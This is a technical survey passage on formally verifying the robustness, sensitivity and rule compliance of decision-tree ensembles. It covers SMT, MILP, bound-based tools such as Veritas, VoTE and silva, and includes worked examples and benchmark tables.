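An SMT solver takes a formula and returns "sat" with a solution if there is one, or "unsat" if there is none. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, writes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression and adds the expressions together. For trees A and B, this gives

If(x ≤ 0.5, 3, −1) + If(x ≤ 0.5, −1, 3).

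To prove that a property always holds, the user adds its negation to the formula and runs the solver to look for a solution. Here the user adds the constraints that 0.35 ≤ x ≤ 0.55 and that the sum is at most 0. The solver first sets x ≤ 0.5 to true, which gives 3 − 1 = 2, and then to false, which gives −1 + 3 = 2. Both sums are above 0, so the solver returns "unsat", which proves that the prediction is the same throughout the interval. If it had returned "sat", the solution would have been a counterexample. The solver's procedure always terminates on these formulas because they use only linear arithmetic on real numbers.

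SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, so they avoid the numerical tolerance of a MILP solver. But the model runs in floating-point arithmetic. XGBoost stores its thresholds as 32-bit numbers, and a formula with slightly different thresholds would describe a slightly different model. Kumar converted the thresholds and inputs to the same 32-bit format and ran every counterexample through the real model. Running the counterexamples can reveal a false "sat" but not a false "unsat", because an "unsat" result comes with no counterexample to run.

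### VeriGB: what SMT could verify in 2019

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, a tool built on the SMT solver Z3, and describes it as the first formal verifier for gradient-boosted models. Kantchelian and colleagues had presented their earlier program as an attack, but it computed exact radii and so already gave equivalent guarantees.

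VeriGB encodes a tree as a list of alternatives, one per leaf. Each alternative contains the comparisons on the path to the leaf and the leaf's value. The formula for the ensemble requires one alternative from every tree to hold for the same input and sets the output to the sum of those leaves' values.

Two optimisations make the formulas easier to solve. Before calling Z3, VeriGB deletes every leaf that the attacker cannot reach within ε. A one-pass analysis starts the same way but then takes the minimum and maximum of the remaining leaf values, whereas VeriGB passes the remaining leaves to an exact search. VeriGB also checks each rival class in a separate thread, so each search only has to determine whether one class can overtake the original prediction. If one thread finds a counterexample, the others stop.

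Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB on 200 MNIST training images, with a limit of ten minutes per image on a 36-core virtual machine. The table shows some of the results for an attacker who can change each pixel by one step on the 0-to-255 scale. "Proved" means proved stable, not necessarily robust.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy (%) | Proved (%) | Counterexample (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
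| 3 | 20 | 87.9 | 16.5 | 83.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4 | 53.5 | 40.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7 | 53.0 | 38.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 60.0 |

At depth 10, increasing the number of trees from 50 to 100 raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points but reduced the share of images proved stable from 53% to 15%. The share of images with counterexamples also fell, so the larger model is not necessarily less robust. Anywhere from 15% to 75% of its images could be stable. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore leave most inputs undecided.

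The timeouts depend on more than model size. On traffic signs with 43 classes, VeriGB left only 1% of the images undecided, even for large models. VeriGB also verified models that predict house prices, checking whether changing the recorded floor areas by up to 160 square feet could change the predicted price by more than $100,000. It had no timeouts for ensembles with fewer than 500 trees and a 16% timeout rate at 500 trees.

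The definite answers also showed that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness. Among MNIST models with accuracy close to 95.7%, one with 100 trees of depth 4 was provably stable on 53% of the images, and one with 18 trees of depth 20 on only 27.5%. The deeper model had no timeouts, so undecided images don't explain its lower figure. High confidence did not guarantee robustness either. One model classified an image as a 1 with 95% confidence, but after changes of at most three brightness steps per pixel, it classified the image as a 7 with 90% confidence.

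### Sensitivity to chosen features

Researchers have since used exact solvers for properties that do not start from a particular input. These searches are usually harder because they have to consider nearly every leaf, whereas with a fixed input and a small ε, most leaves are unreachable and the verifier can delete them.

One such property is sensitivity, which Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) study in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can receive different, confident predictions. In the paper's example, two loan applicants are 25-year-old men, one spending 55,000 and the other 50,000, and the model confidently approves one and rejects the other. If the chosen features are protected attributes such as race or gender, such a pair is evidence of discrimination.

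*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ahmad and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard and solved it with a pseudo-Boolean encoding, which consists of linear constraints on 0-1 variables. A follow-up, *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), uses MILP and handles ensembles of up to 800 trees with depth 8. It also covers models with more than two classes.

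Varshney and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard for trees of depth 1, although Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm verifies such stumps quickly against an L∞ attacker. Suppose that three stumps on ordinary features add either 0 or 3, 0 or 5, and 0 or 8 to the total, and that the ensemble also subtracts 11. A fourth stump, on the sensitive feature, adds either 0.5 or −0.5. The sensitive feature decides the prediction only if the other three stumps add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. Finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm starts from a fixed input, so it only has to find the lowest total the attacker can reach, and it can do so one feature at a time.

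A genuine sensitive pair can still be of little use. Varshney and colleagues report that earlier methods often return inputs far from anything in the training data, so they add constraints that keep the pair close to the data. The ability to add constraints is valuable here, but a negative answer then rules out only pairs close to the data.

Even a realistic pair does not show how common the problem is, so Naik and colleagues count the regions of the input space where changing the sensitive features can alter the output by more than a chosen amount. Counting is harder than finding one example, so their tool, XCount, estimates the number within a stated error and confidence level. They tested it on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, much smaller than the largest ensembles in Varshney and colleagues' work.

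### Glitches

A robustness violation is not always a fault in the model. If a university admits students above a certain grade, two students with almost equal grades can rightly get different decisions. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for a more suspicious pattern, in which the output changes sharply and then changes back as one feature increases slightly. For example, the model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

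The solver found an example in a breast-cancer model. As a measure of the shape of cell nuclei increased from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted likelihood of cancer fell from 80% to 29% and then rose to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the published example also lists a standard error of −0.6 for the radius. A standard error cannot be negative, so although the fault in the model is real, no patient could have this input. A constraint on that feature would have excluded the input.

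Deciding whether a glitch of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues adapt Kantchelian and colleagues' program by making three copies of its variables, one for each point of the glitch. They tested 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees and a time limit of 5,000 seconds per query. In some queries they searched for the largest glitch in any feature, and in others they checked whether a particular feature had a glitch above a small fixed size. The table gives results for five of the models, with averages that exclude timeouts.

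| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Largest glitch, Gurobi (s) | One feature, Gurobi (s, average) | One feature, Z3 (s, average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 20 | 5 | 8 | 540 | 0.8 | 1,149 |
| Breast cancer | 60 | 3 | 22 | Timeout | 1.0 | 718 |
| Web spam, ordinary training | 100 | 8 | 99 | 427 | 393 | All timed out |
| Steel plate defects | 500 | 5 | 21 | 4,459 | 585 | All timed out |
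| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 3 | 3,656 | 626 | All timed out |

Gurobi, the MILP solver, was much faster than Z3, the SMT solver, which timed out on every query for 10 of the 15 models. On the one-feature queries, Gurobi had timeouts for only three models, but its search for the largest glitch did not finish for five. One of those five had only 60 trees of depth 3, while the search finished on a model with 700 trees of depth 5 and three features. As with VeriGB, the number of trees poorly predicts how long an exact answer will take.

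The comparison favours MILP for this problem. It does not show that MILP is always faster, because it tests only one SMT solver and one encoding, and the three linked inputs make the formulas unusually large.

### Physical rules for a ground-failure model

Kumar used Z3 to check whether a model with 100 trees of depth 5 obeys known physical rules. The model predicts lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways, usually towards a riverbank or similar edge. It was trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, with four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest such edge, slope and strength of shaking. The model is 82.5% accurate.

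Kumar tested four rules. The model should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, and stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. It also should not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 kilometres from an edge with shaking below 0.35 g, or at the flattest of those sites. Z3 found a violation of each rule within a second. In one counterexample, the groundwater was 5.001 metres deep and the predicted probability of spreading was 52%.

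Ordinary testing would probably have missed some of these faults. Kumar also checked the rule about distant sites on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs, which took 184 seconds and found no violation, whereas Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The faulty region was about 5 metres wide in the distance feature and limited to almost flat ground, so it fell between the grid points. Such a narrow fault may not matter in practice, because the thresholds in the rules are themselves engineering judgements for one city.

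Kumar then retrained the model so that its prediction could move in only one direction as groundwater depth, distance or shaking increased, but left slope unconstrained. Accuracy fell to 69.3%, and the model still violated every rule except the one about shaking. The slowest query took 1,331 seconds for an explainable boosting machine, a different kind of model that adds up lookup tables for single features and pairs of features.

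Proving the rule about shaking for the retrained trees took 480 seconds, because the formula had to contain two copies of the ensemble, one for each level of shaking. Kumar proved it in a total of 0.6 seconds by checking each of the 100 trees separately. This works because if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, neither does their sum.

This shortcut is sound but not complete. Tree A fails the separate check because its output falls from 3 to −1 as x increases, even though the sum of trees A and B never falls. The retrained model passes because its training forced every tree to satisfy the rule. For an ensemble trained without that restriction, a failed check on one tree would not show whether the whole ensemble breaks the rule, and only the slower query on the whole ensemble could determine that.

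## The case for bounds that can stop early

An exact solver that runs out of time may leave a user with only an attack, which gives an upper bound on the exact radius r* but doesn't guarantee robustness at any radius. An alternative is to compute a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on r*, and improve it for as long as time allows. Such a bound is often enough in practice. For example, if measurement errors are at most 0.01, a certified radius of 0.012 proves that they cannot change the prediction, whether r* is 0.013 or 0.05.

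Bounds that can stop early could save a lot of time. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) found that a MILP solver took an average of about 10 to 2,500 seconds per input on their larger datasets. At those speeds, checking 100,000 training inputs would take between 11 days and almost eight years.

### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues obtain their bounds by turning the ensemble into a graph. Each node is a leaf whose box overlaps the perturbation set, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so edges only run between different trees. An altered input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the boxes of these leaves all contain it.

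Checking pairs of boxes is enough to show that such an input exists. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share at least one point, and the region they share is itself a box. Most shapes lack this property. The three sides of a triangle, for example, meet in pairs, but no point lies on all three.

The proof works one feature at a time. On each feature, a box is an interval (l, r]. Let L be the largest left end of any interval and R the smallest right end. The intervals with these ends overlap, so L < R, and every number in (L, R] lies in all the intervals. Choosing one such number for each feature gives a point that lies in every box.

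Some permitted input therefore reaches a given set of K leaves, one per tree, exactly when the leaves form a clique, meaning that an edge joins every pair of them. The verifier has to determine whether any clique with one leaf per tree has a total that changes the prediction. For trees A and B, the graph has four nodes and two edges, one for each possible combination of leaves, and both combinations have the total 2.

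The graph also explains the running time of min(nᴷ, (2Kn)ᵈ) for K trees with n leaves each and d features. The first expression counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Chen and colleagues take the second from a theorem about graphs of boxes, but it also follows from counting cells in the input space. The Kn leaf boxes have at most 2Kn ends along each feature, and these ends divide the space into roughly (2Kn)ᵈ cells. All the points in a cell reach the same leaves.

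To list the cliques, the algorithm starts with two trees and finds every overlapping pair of leaves. It replaces each pair with a new node, whose box is the region the two leaves share and whose value is the sum of their values. It then compares these new nodes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. Because of the result about boxes, one comparison with the shared region replaces a separate comparison with each leaf in the combination. The full list is still too long for most large ensembles, but a partial list gives a valid bound.

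### Bounds that improve level by level

Suppose the original prediction is positive, and let v* be the lowest total that any permitted input can produce. (Chen and colleagues reverse the signs and look for the highest total, which is equivalent.) If a verifier proves a positive lower bound on v*, the prediction is safe.

The simplest bound adds up the lowest reachable leaf value of each tree, as a one-pass analysis does. A slightly better one uses the edges between consecutive trees. It looks for the cheapest path that visits one leaf per tree and moves only between overlapping leaves. For a leaf i with value vᵢ, the lowest total of any path that ends there is

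dᵢ = vᵢ + min dⱼ,

where j ranges over the leaves of the previous tree that overlap with leaf i. The smallest d in the last tree is the bound. This is dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones.

For trees A and B, the path bound is exact. Tree B's −1 leaf overlaps only with tree A's +3 leaf, and tree B's +3 leaf only with tree A's −1 leaf, so both paths total 2. But suppose a third tree, C, tests an unrelated feature and returns 0 or 1, with both leaves reachable. In the order A, C, B, a path can go from tree A's −1 leaf through tree C's 0 leaf to tree B's −1 leaf, so the bound falls to −2, although the true minimum is still 2. In the order A, B, C, the bound is 2. The path bound can therefore fall below the true minimum when trees that share features are not next to each other.

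Merging removes this error in stages. The algorithm divides the trees into groups of T, lists every clique within each group, and treats each group as a single tree whose leaves are the merged nodes. It then applies the summed bound or the path bound to the groups. The bound cannot get worse, because merging eliminates only impossible combinations. The algorithm can then merge the groups in the same way, and once a single group is left, the bound equals v*.

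Merging trees A and B leaves two nodes, one for x ≤ 0.5 and one for x > 0.5, each with the value 2. This single merge raises the lower bound from −2 to 2, which is exact. With tree C included, the result again depends on the merge order, because the algorithm groups trees by their position in the ensemble, not by the features they share. If it merges A with C first, the summed bound stays at −2 until the next level.

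The computation needed at each level limits how far the merging can go. With groups of two and 32 leaves per tree, a group can contain up to 1,024 combinations at the first level, about a million at the second and about 10¹² at the third. The actual numbers are usually much lower because the attacker cannot reach most leaves, but they still grow quickly.

Chen and colleagues turn these bounds into a certified radius by running a ten-step binary search over ε and keeping the largest value for which the algorithm found a proof.

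The method works for any box, not only for L∞ balls. Chen and colleagues let one MNIST pixel take any value while fixing the others, and proved that for many pixels no value would change the prediction. These proofs cover one pixel at a time, so altering two pixels together might still change the prediction. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) studies bounds for other distance measures.

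### Results on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the method on boosted ensembles of between 4 and 1,000 trees. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and averaged the certified radius over 500 inputs per dataset. The table shows results for models with standard training, using the summed bound after merging. "LP" is a linear program that drops the whole-number requirement from Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP. Times are averages per input and include the whole binary search.

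| Dataset | Exact radius | Certified ÷ exact | LP bound ÷ exact | MILP time | LP time | Multi-level time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.012 s | 0.009 s | 0.001 s |
| Forest cover* | 0.028 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 355 s | 154 s | 3.39 s |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.061 s | 0.026 s | 0.018 s |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 0.014 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 1,150 s | 898 s | 11.8 s |
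| HIGGS* | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68 min | 50 min | 1.29 s |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 4.64 s | 2.67 s | 0.101 s |
| MNIST* | 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 367 s | 332 s | 5.14 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 47.2 s | 39.7 s | 0.404 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.057 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 23.0 s | 11.6 s | 0.585 s |

*MILP and LP results cover only 50 inputs because of their long running times.

The certified radius was between 66% and 100% of the exact radius. The speedup was largest for the 300-tree model on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, where the multi-level method was more than 3,000 times faster than MILP.

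The results were similar for models trained to resist attacks, with ratios from 0.70 on forest cover to 1.00 on breast cancer. On MNIST, robust training raised the average exact radius from 0.011 to 0.264, and the multi-level method certified an average radius of 0.253. The method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for MILP, and proved 78% of the test images robust to changes of up to 0.2.

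The path bound added little for the extra time it took. On the standard HIGGS model, it raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.82 but increased the time per input from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. Extra levels of merging can close the gap completely on small models. For a diabetes model with 20 trees, the certified radius converged to the exact one as Chen and colleagues added levels.

The ratios in the starred rows are less reliable than the others. They divide an average over 500 inputs by an average over 50, so part of the difference may come from the choice of inputs. All the models are boosted ensembles. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that random forests seem harder to verify exactly, so the ratios and times may not apply to forests.

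### Why relaxing the integer program does not help

Dropping the whole-number requirement from a MILP is a standard way to get a fast bound. Every real attack still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the minimum cannot rise, and the result is a valid lower bound on r*. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the relaxed program took between 43% and 90% as long as MILP on the standard models and gave a bound less than a third of the exact radius.

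The small tree with the input (13, 4), for which r* = 3, shows why the bound is weak. The relaxed program can set the variable for x₁ ≤ 10 to 0.5, which places half of the input in the −1 leaf and half in a +1 leaf. The total is then 0, which counts as a misclassification, but the program counts only half the distance, so its bound is 1.5. In a larger ensemble, the program can also place a tenth of the input in a distant leaf with a very low value and count only a tenth of the distance to that leaf.

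The relaxed program uses one shared variable for the test x ≤ 0.5 in trees A and B, so its weakness does not come from treating the trees separately. When that variable is a fraction, the two trees' outputs still sum to 2. The program therefore proves robustness in this example, where the summed bound fails.

Some of the relaxation's fractional solutions do not correspond to any mixture of real inputs. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, give an example with a single tree that tests w ≤ 5 and then w ≤ 2. The relaxation allows a solution with half its weight on the leaf between 2 and 5 and half on the leaf above 5, in which the comparison w ≤ 2 is half true even though the leaf where w ≤ 2 has no weight. Their example uses the program from Mišić's *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017), which has nearly the same variables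 and constraints as Kantchelian and colleagues' program.

Such solutions also slow down the exact solver, because branch and bound takes its bounds from the relaxation, and loose bounds let it discard few cases.

Chen and colleagues do not explain why the relaxed program was slow, but its size is a likely reason. Relaxation removes the search over whole numbers but keeps every variable and constraint. The HIGGS model has 300 trees of depth 8, which allows up to 76,800 leaves. Because the program minimises the radius, it has no fixed radius with which to rule out distant leaves in advance. The multi-level method fixes the radius ε at each step and keeps only the leaves that a perturbation of that size can reach.

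A different formulation could give better bounds. Biggs and Perakis propose one that has no fractional corner solutions for a single tree, and another that has none when all splits are on the same feature. Neither guarantee covers an ensemble with many features, or a program with extra constraints such as requiring a misclassification. In the small tree, the half-and-half solution is a mixture of two actual inputs, so even their single-tree formulation would give 1.5.

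### Veritas: searching the most dangerous combinations first

Merging enumerates every possible combination of leaves in a group, although most of them have totals too high to affect the bound. Devos, Meert and Davis designed their tool, Veritas, to avoid this work. It builds combinations one tree at a time and always extends the one that could lead to the lowest total.

For each partial combination s, Veritas computes

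f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. To compute h(s), Veritas adds up the lowest leaf value in each remaining tree, among the leaves that overlap the region shared by the chosen ones. The published version maximises the total, so it uses the highest values. The search is a form of A*, a method best known for finding shortest routes.

The estimate f(s) is never higher than the lowest total that s can lead to, so the smallest estimate among the unexplored combinations is a lower bound on v*. As a combination grows, its shared region shrinks and its estimate never falls. If the search runs until the combination with the smallest estimate is complete, that estimate equals v*.

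For trees A and B, the search starts with no leaves chosen and an estimate of −1 − 1 = −2. It then tries both leaves of tree A. The +3 leaf overlaps only with tree B's −1 leaf, and the −1 leaf only with tree B's +3 leaf, so both estimates are 2. The lower bound is now positive, so the search can stop with a proof of robustness.

Veritas also computes an upper bound on v*. In some searches it gives h(s) less weight, so they reach complete combinations sooner, though not necessarily the best ones. The leaf boxes in a complete combination share a region, and any point in that region is a real input, so its total is at least v*. If the total is low enough to change the prediction, the input is a successful attack. Robustness for a fixed ε is settled once the lower bound rises above 0 or the upper bound falls to 0 or below, even if the two bounds haven't met.

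These concrete inputs can also reveal problems in the training data. Devos and colleagues used Veritas on a soccer model to find the shots from outside the penalty area with the highest predicted chance of a goal. Some were next to the corner flags. In the data, 8 of the 11 shots from those areas were goals, probably because labellers recorded a kick from there as a shot only if it led to a goal or a save.

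Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MILP and with Chen and colleagues' method on seven datasets, with 100 to 900 inputs per dataset. They trained new models with the same numbers of trees and depths as Chen and colleagues' models. Each percentage is the share of the exact radius that a method certified.

| Dataset | MILP time (s) | Multi-level: certified | Multi-level: time (s) | Veritas: certified | Veritas: time (s) |
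|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 37.3 | 56.9% | 2.88 | 99.2% | 0.505 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 86.8% | 0.253 | 90.8% | 6.47 |
| HIGGS | 2,640 | 46.3% | 2.87 | 88.1% | 1.45 |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 | 90.0% | 2.82 | 99.5% | 0.33 |
| MNIST | 30.2 | 83.5% | 4.26 | 85.5% | 2.21 |
| Web spam | 36.2 | 68.5% | 1.17 | 94.7% | 1.34 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.66 | 91.7% | 0.0707 | 95.1% | 1.6 |

Veritas certified a larger radius than the multi-level method on every dataset. On HIGGS, it certified almost twice the radius in half the time. On MNIST, it gained only two percentage points, and on Fashion-MNIST it gained four but took about 25 times as long.

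The multi-level method did much worse on forest cover, HIGGS and MNIST than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where its ratios were 0.79, 0.79 and 1.00. For four datasets, including these three, the earlier ratios compared results from different numbers of inputs. The models also differed, so the cause is uncertain, but the earlier ratios for these three datasets were probably too favourable.

MILP was faster than in the earlier tests, which Devos and colleagues attribute to better solvers. It beat Veritas on the digits 2 and 6 even though the model had 1,000 trees, and they could not explain why. They also concede that an exact result is sometimes worth the extra time.

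A MILP solver computes upper and lower bounds during its search too, so in principle a user could stop it early. In these tests, however, stopping each run once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes of the solver's 114-hour total. Veritas ran for 2.7 hours in total, and its answer was within 20% of the exact one in 82% of cases.

The multi-level method is hard to stop at a chosen time because each level takes much longer than the last. On ten forest-cover inputs, two levels took an average of 0.43 seconds and three took 11 seconds. With four levels, the method ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory. Veritas improves its bounds in much smaller steps and never used more than 150 megabytes in the comparison.

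### When the exact radius is unknown

Calculating a ratio such as 0.79 requires the exact radius. Lower bounds are most useful for models that an exact solver cannot handle, so the ratio is unknown for those models. A certified radius of 0.01 might then mean that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose. Good ratios on smaller models do not show which, since the ratio varied widely even among models that MILP could solve.

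An attack gives an upper bound on r*, but the bound is useful only if the attack finds small changes. Chen and colleagues also ran a general-purpose attack that uses only the model's predictions. On the standard HIGGS model, the average certified radius was 0.0022 and the average attack size was 0.015, nearly seven times as large. The average r* was 0.0028, so most of this gap came from the attack.

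Attacks designed for trees come closer. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that starts from any altered input that changes the prediction and records which leaf it reaches in each tree. The attack then looks at combinations that differ from this one in exactly one leaf, whose leaves share a region, and that still change the prediction. It moves to the combination closest to the original input and repeats the process until no such move brings it closer. Chen and colleagues' result about boxes makes it easy to check whether a new combination is possible.

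On an MNIST model with 200 trees per class, Zhang and colleagues' attack took 0.237 seconds per image and found changes that were on average 2.07 times as large as the exact minimum, r*. MILP took 375 seconds to find r* itself. Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube attack, the best of the three other approximate attacks compared, found changes 4 times as large as r*. In its two MNIST tests, the multi-level method certified a radius of 84% to 100% of r*. Together, a lower bound that tight and Zhang and colleagues' attack would typically place r* within a factor of about 2 to 2.5 in a few seconds.

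Veritas can sometimes close the gap without an exact solver. In a preprint with the same title as the 2021 paper, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) tested an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. For each of 1,260 pairs of an image and a target digit, they searched for the smallest change that would make the model prefer the target. In 99% of cases, Veritas proved that its radius was optimal. Pixel values are whole numbers, so if no attack exists within 7.9 steps of brightness and Veritas finds one within 8.3, the smallest successful change must be 8.

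These radii compare only two digits, and the target digit can beat the original one without becoming the prediction. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) describe a three-class forest that never predicts class 0. On one input, classes 0, 1 and 2 score 15, 6 and 18, so class 0 beats class 1 but loses to class 2. On another, they score 16, 20 and 8, so class 0 beats class 2 but loses to class 1. Checking one rival at a time would wrongly suggest that an attacker might be able to obtain class 0. On benchmark datasets, Devos et al. found that pairwise checks gave incorrect results in 7% to 30% of cases.

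This problem affects attacks that aim for a particular class. A pairwise proof that the target class can never outscore some rival is still valid, but a pairwise "attack" may not produce the target class. The problem does not affect the basic question of whether the prediction can change at all, because it changes as soon as any one rival outscores the original class.

On harder problems, the two bounds often do not meet in time. The 2020 preprint also reports a search for the highest output of ensembles with 25 to 500 trees, with random limits on the features and 30 seconds per problem. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the multi-level method. The gap between Veritas's bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the four datasets, and in 69% on the fourth, a particle-physics dataset. The multi-level method's gap was that small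 in 3% to 11% of cases on the first three datasets.

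## The case for refining the abstraction until it is exact

Splitting the perturbation set into smaller pieces improves a bound in the same way as merging leaves or searching through their combinations, by excluding combinations that no input can reach. Each tree tends to have fewer reachable leaves on a smaller piece, and once every tree has only one, a one-pass analysis of that piece is exact. VoTE and silva both repeat the one-pass analysis on smaller and smaller pieces. This makes them complete verifiers for ensembles with ordinary threshold splits and an L∞ attacker, although abstract interpretation is usually described as incomplete.

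Refinement is an older technique in program analysis. In the version Urban and Miné describe, a tool builds a simplified model of a program and looks for violations in it. If the tool cannot prove the program correct, it uses the violation it found to build a more detailed model and tries again. Microsoft has checked Windows device drivers this way. The process never ends for some programs, but it always ends for a tree ensemble because there are finitely many trees, each with finitely many leaves.

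### VoTE splits along one tree at a time

The first version of VoTE could either bound the ensemble's outputs in a single pass or list every possible combination of leaves, which was exact but too slow for models with many features. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) combined the two methods. The new version tries a single pass first and splits the input region only if the result is inconclusive.

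VoTE splits a region by picking a tree and intersecting the region with each of the tree's leaf boxes. Within each resulting part, that tree has one output, so only the remaining trees contribute uncertainty. If a part is still undecided, VoTE splits it along another tree. Once it has split a part along every tree, every tree's output is fixed there, so the check is conclusive.

The later paper by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani writes this as a recursive function V. Let F be the set of trees not yet used and X the current region. If the check on X is inconclusive, the function chooses a tree T with leaf boxes X₁, …, X_k and returns

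V(F, X) = V(F∖{T}, X ∩ X₁) and … and V(F∖{T}, X ∩ X_k).

VoTE returns "true" only if every part passes. It finishes one part before starting the next, and its calls are never nested more deeply than the number of trees. Its memory use therefore grows only linearly with the number of trees, although its running time can grow exponentially.

The check is a separate component, so the same loop can verify properties other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani demonstrated this on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. They trained 45 boosted ensembles, each with 200 trees of depth 10, to imitate the prototype's neural networks, and checked them against ten requirements. One requirement limits the advice to "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". The training data contained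 no violations, but VoTE found that some models violated four of the ten requirements. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took about ten minutes.

### The loop in silva

Ranzato and Zanella built silva on the same principle. Unlike the 2019 version of VoTE, silva returns counterexamples, and its algorithm works with any suitable abstract domain, not only boxes. For an input x with a single predicted label, the loop has six steps.

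1. Start with the whole perturbation set as the only piece.
2. Run a one-pass analysis on each piece to find the labels that its inputs might receive.
3. If only x's label remains, accept the piece.
4. If the analysis rules out x's label, stop and report the piece. Every input in it is a counterexample.
5. If x's label and at least one other remain, take the next tree and split the piece into its intersections with that tree's reachable leaf boxes. Then return to step 2.
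6. After splitting along the last tree, analyse the new pieces once more. The model is stable if no piece has any label other than x's.

Trees A and B, whose outputs always sum to 2, need only one split. The first analysis of the perturbation set [0.35, 0.55] is inconclusive, so the loop splits it along tree A into [0.35, 0.5] and (0.5, 0.55]. The total is 2 on both pieces, and the loop accepts them.

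If tree B's threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.501, the ensemble becomes vulnerable. The total on [0.35, 0.5] is still 2. On (0.5, 0.55], tree A returns −1 but tree B can return −1 or 3, so the total lies between −2 and 2. Splitting this piece at tree B's threshold gives (0.5, 0.501], where the total is −2, and (0.501, 0.55], where it is 2. The loop reports (0.5, 0.501] as a box of counterexamples.

Any input from such a box is a concrete attack. In Ranzato and Zanella's example, a forest of 100 trees correctly classifies an image as a 7, but changing each pixel by at most one brightness step makes the digits 2 and 7 tie for the top score. The tool counts this tie as an instability because the set of top-scoring labels has changed.

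### Two errors in the published pseudocode

Algorithm 1 in Ranzato and Zanella's paper differs from these six steps in two places. Taken literally, it can give wrong answers.

When the printed algorithm splits an undecided piece, it keeps the whole box of each reachable leaf, not just the part inside the piece, so the new pieces can extend beyond the perturbation set. Suppose we add a third tree to the original trees A and B that returns −5 if x ≤ 0.2 and 0 otherwise. No permitted input reaches the −5 leaf, so the ensemble is still robust on [0.35, 0.55]. But after splitting along tree A, the printed algorithm continues with every x ≤ 0.5 instead of [0.35, 0.5]. If it then splits along the new tree, one piece is x ≤ 0.2, where the total is 3 − 1 − 5 = −3. The algorithm would report this piece as a set of counterexamples, although the attacker cannot produce any of them.

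The printed algorithm also leaves out the last analysis, so its final answer uses labels computed before splitting along the last tree. If each leaf stores only one number, the yes-or-no answer is still correct, because all the other trees have fixed outputs by then and real inputs produce both the lowest and the highest total. But in the example with the threshold 0.501, the algorithm would answer "unstable" without finding the box of counterexamples. If leaves store several scores, even the yes-or-no answer can be wrong. The algorithm would call the single tree with three labels and overlapping score ranges unstable, although both of its leaves predict label 1.

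These are probably errors in the write-up, not the tool. According to the comments in the pseudocode, the pieces must partition the original set, which they do only if the algorithm takes the intersections. VoTE's published algorithm takes the intersections and analyses every piece, including the last ones. The two tools also gave matching results when Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran them on the same models.

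### Why the answers are exact

The formal guarantee is Ranzato and Zanella's Theorem 4.5. If the abstract domain is exact for every comparison in the trees, then, for every input x and every description a,

the algorithm returns "stable" for a ⇔ the ensemble is stable on γ(a).

One direction is ordinary soundness, because the accepted pieces cover the whole set.

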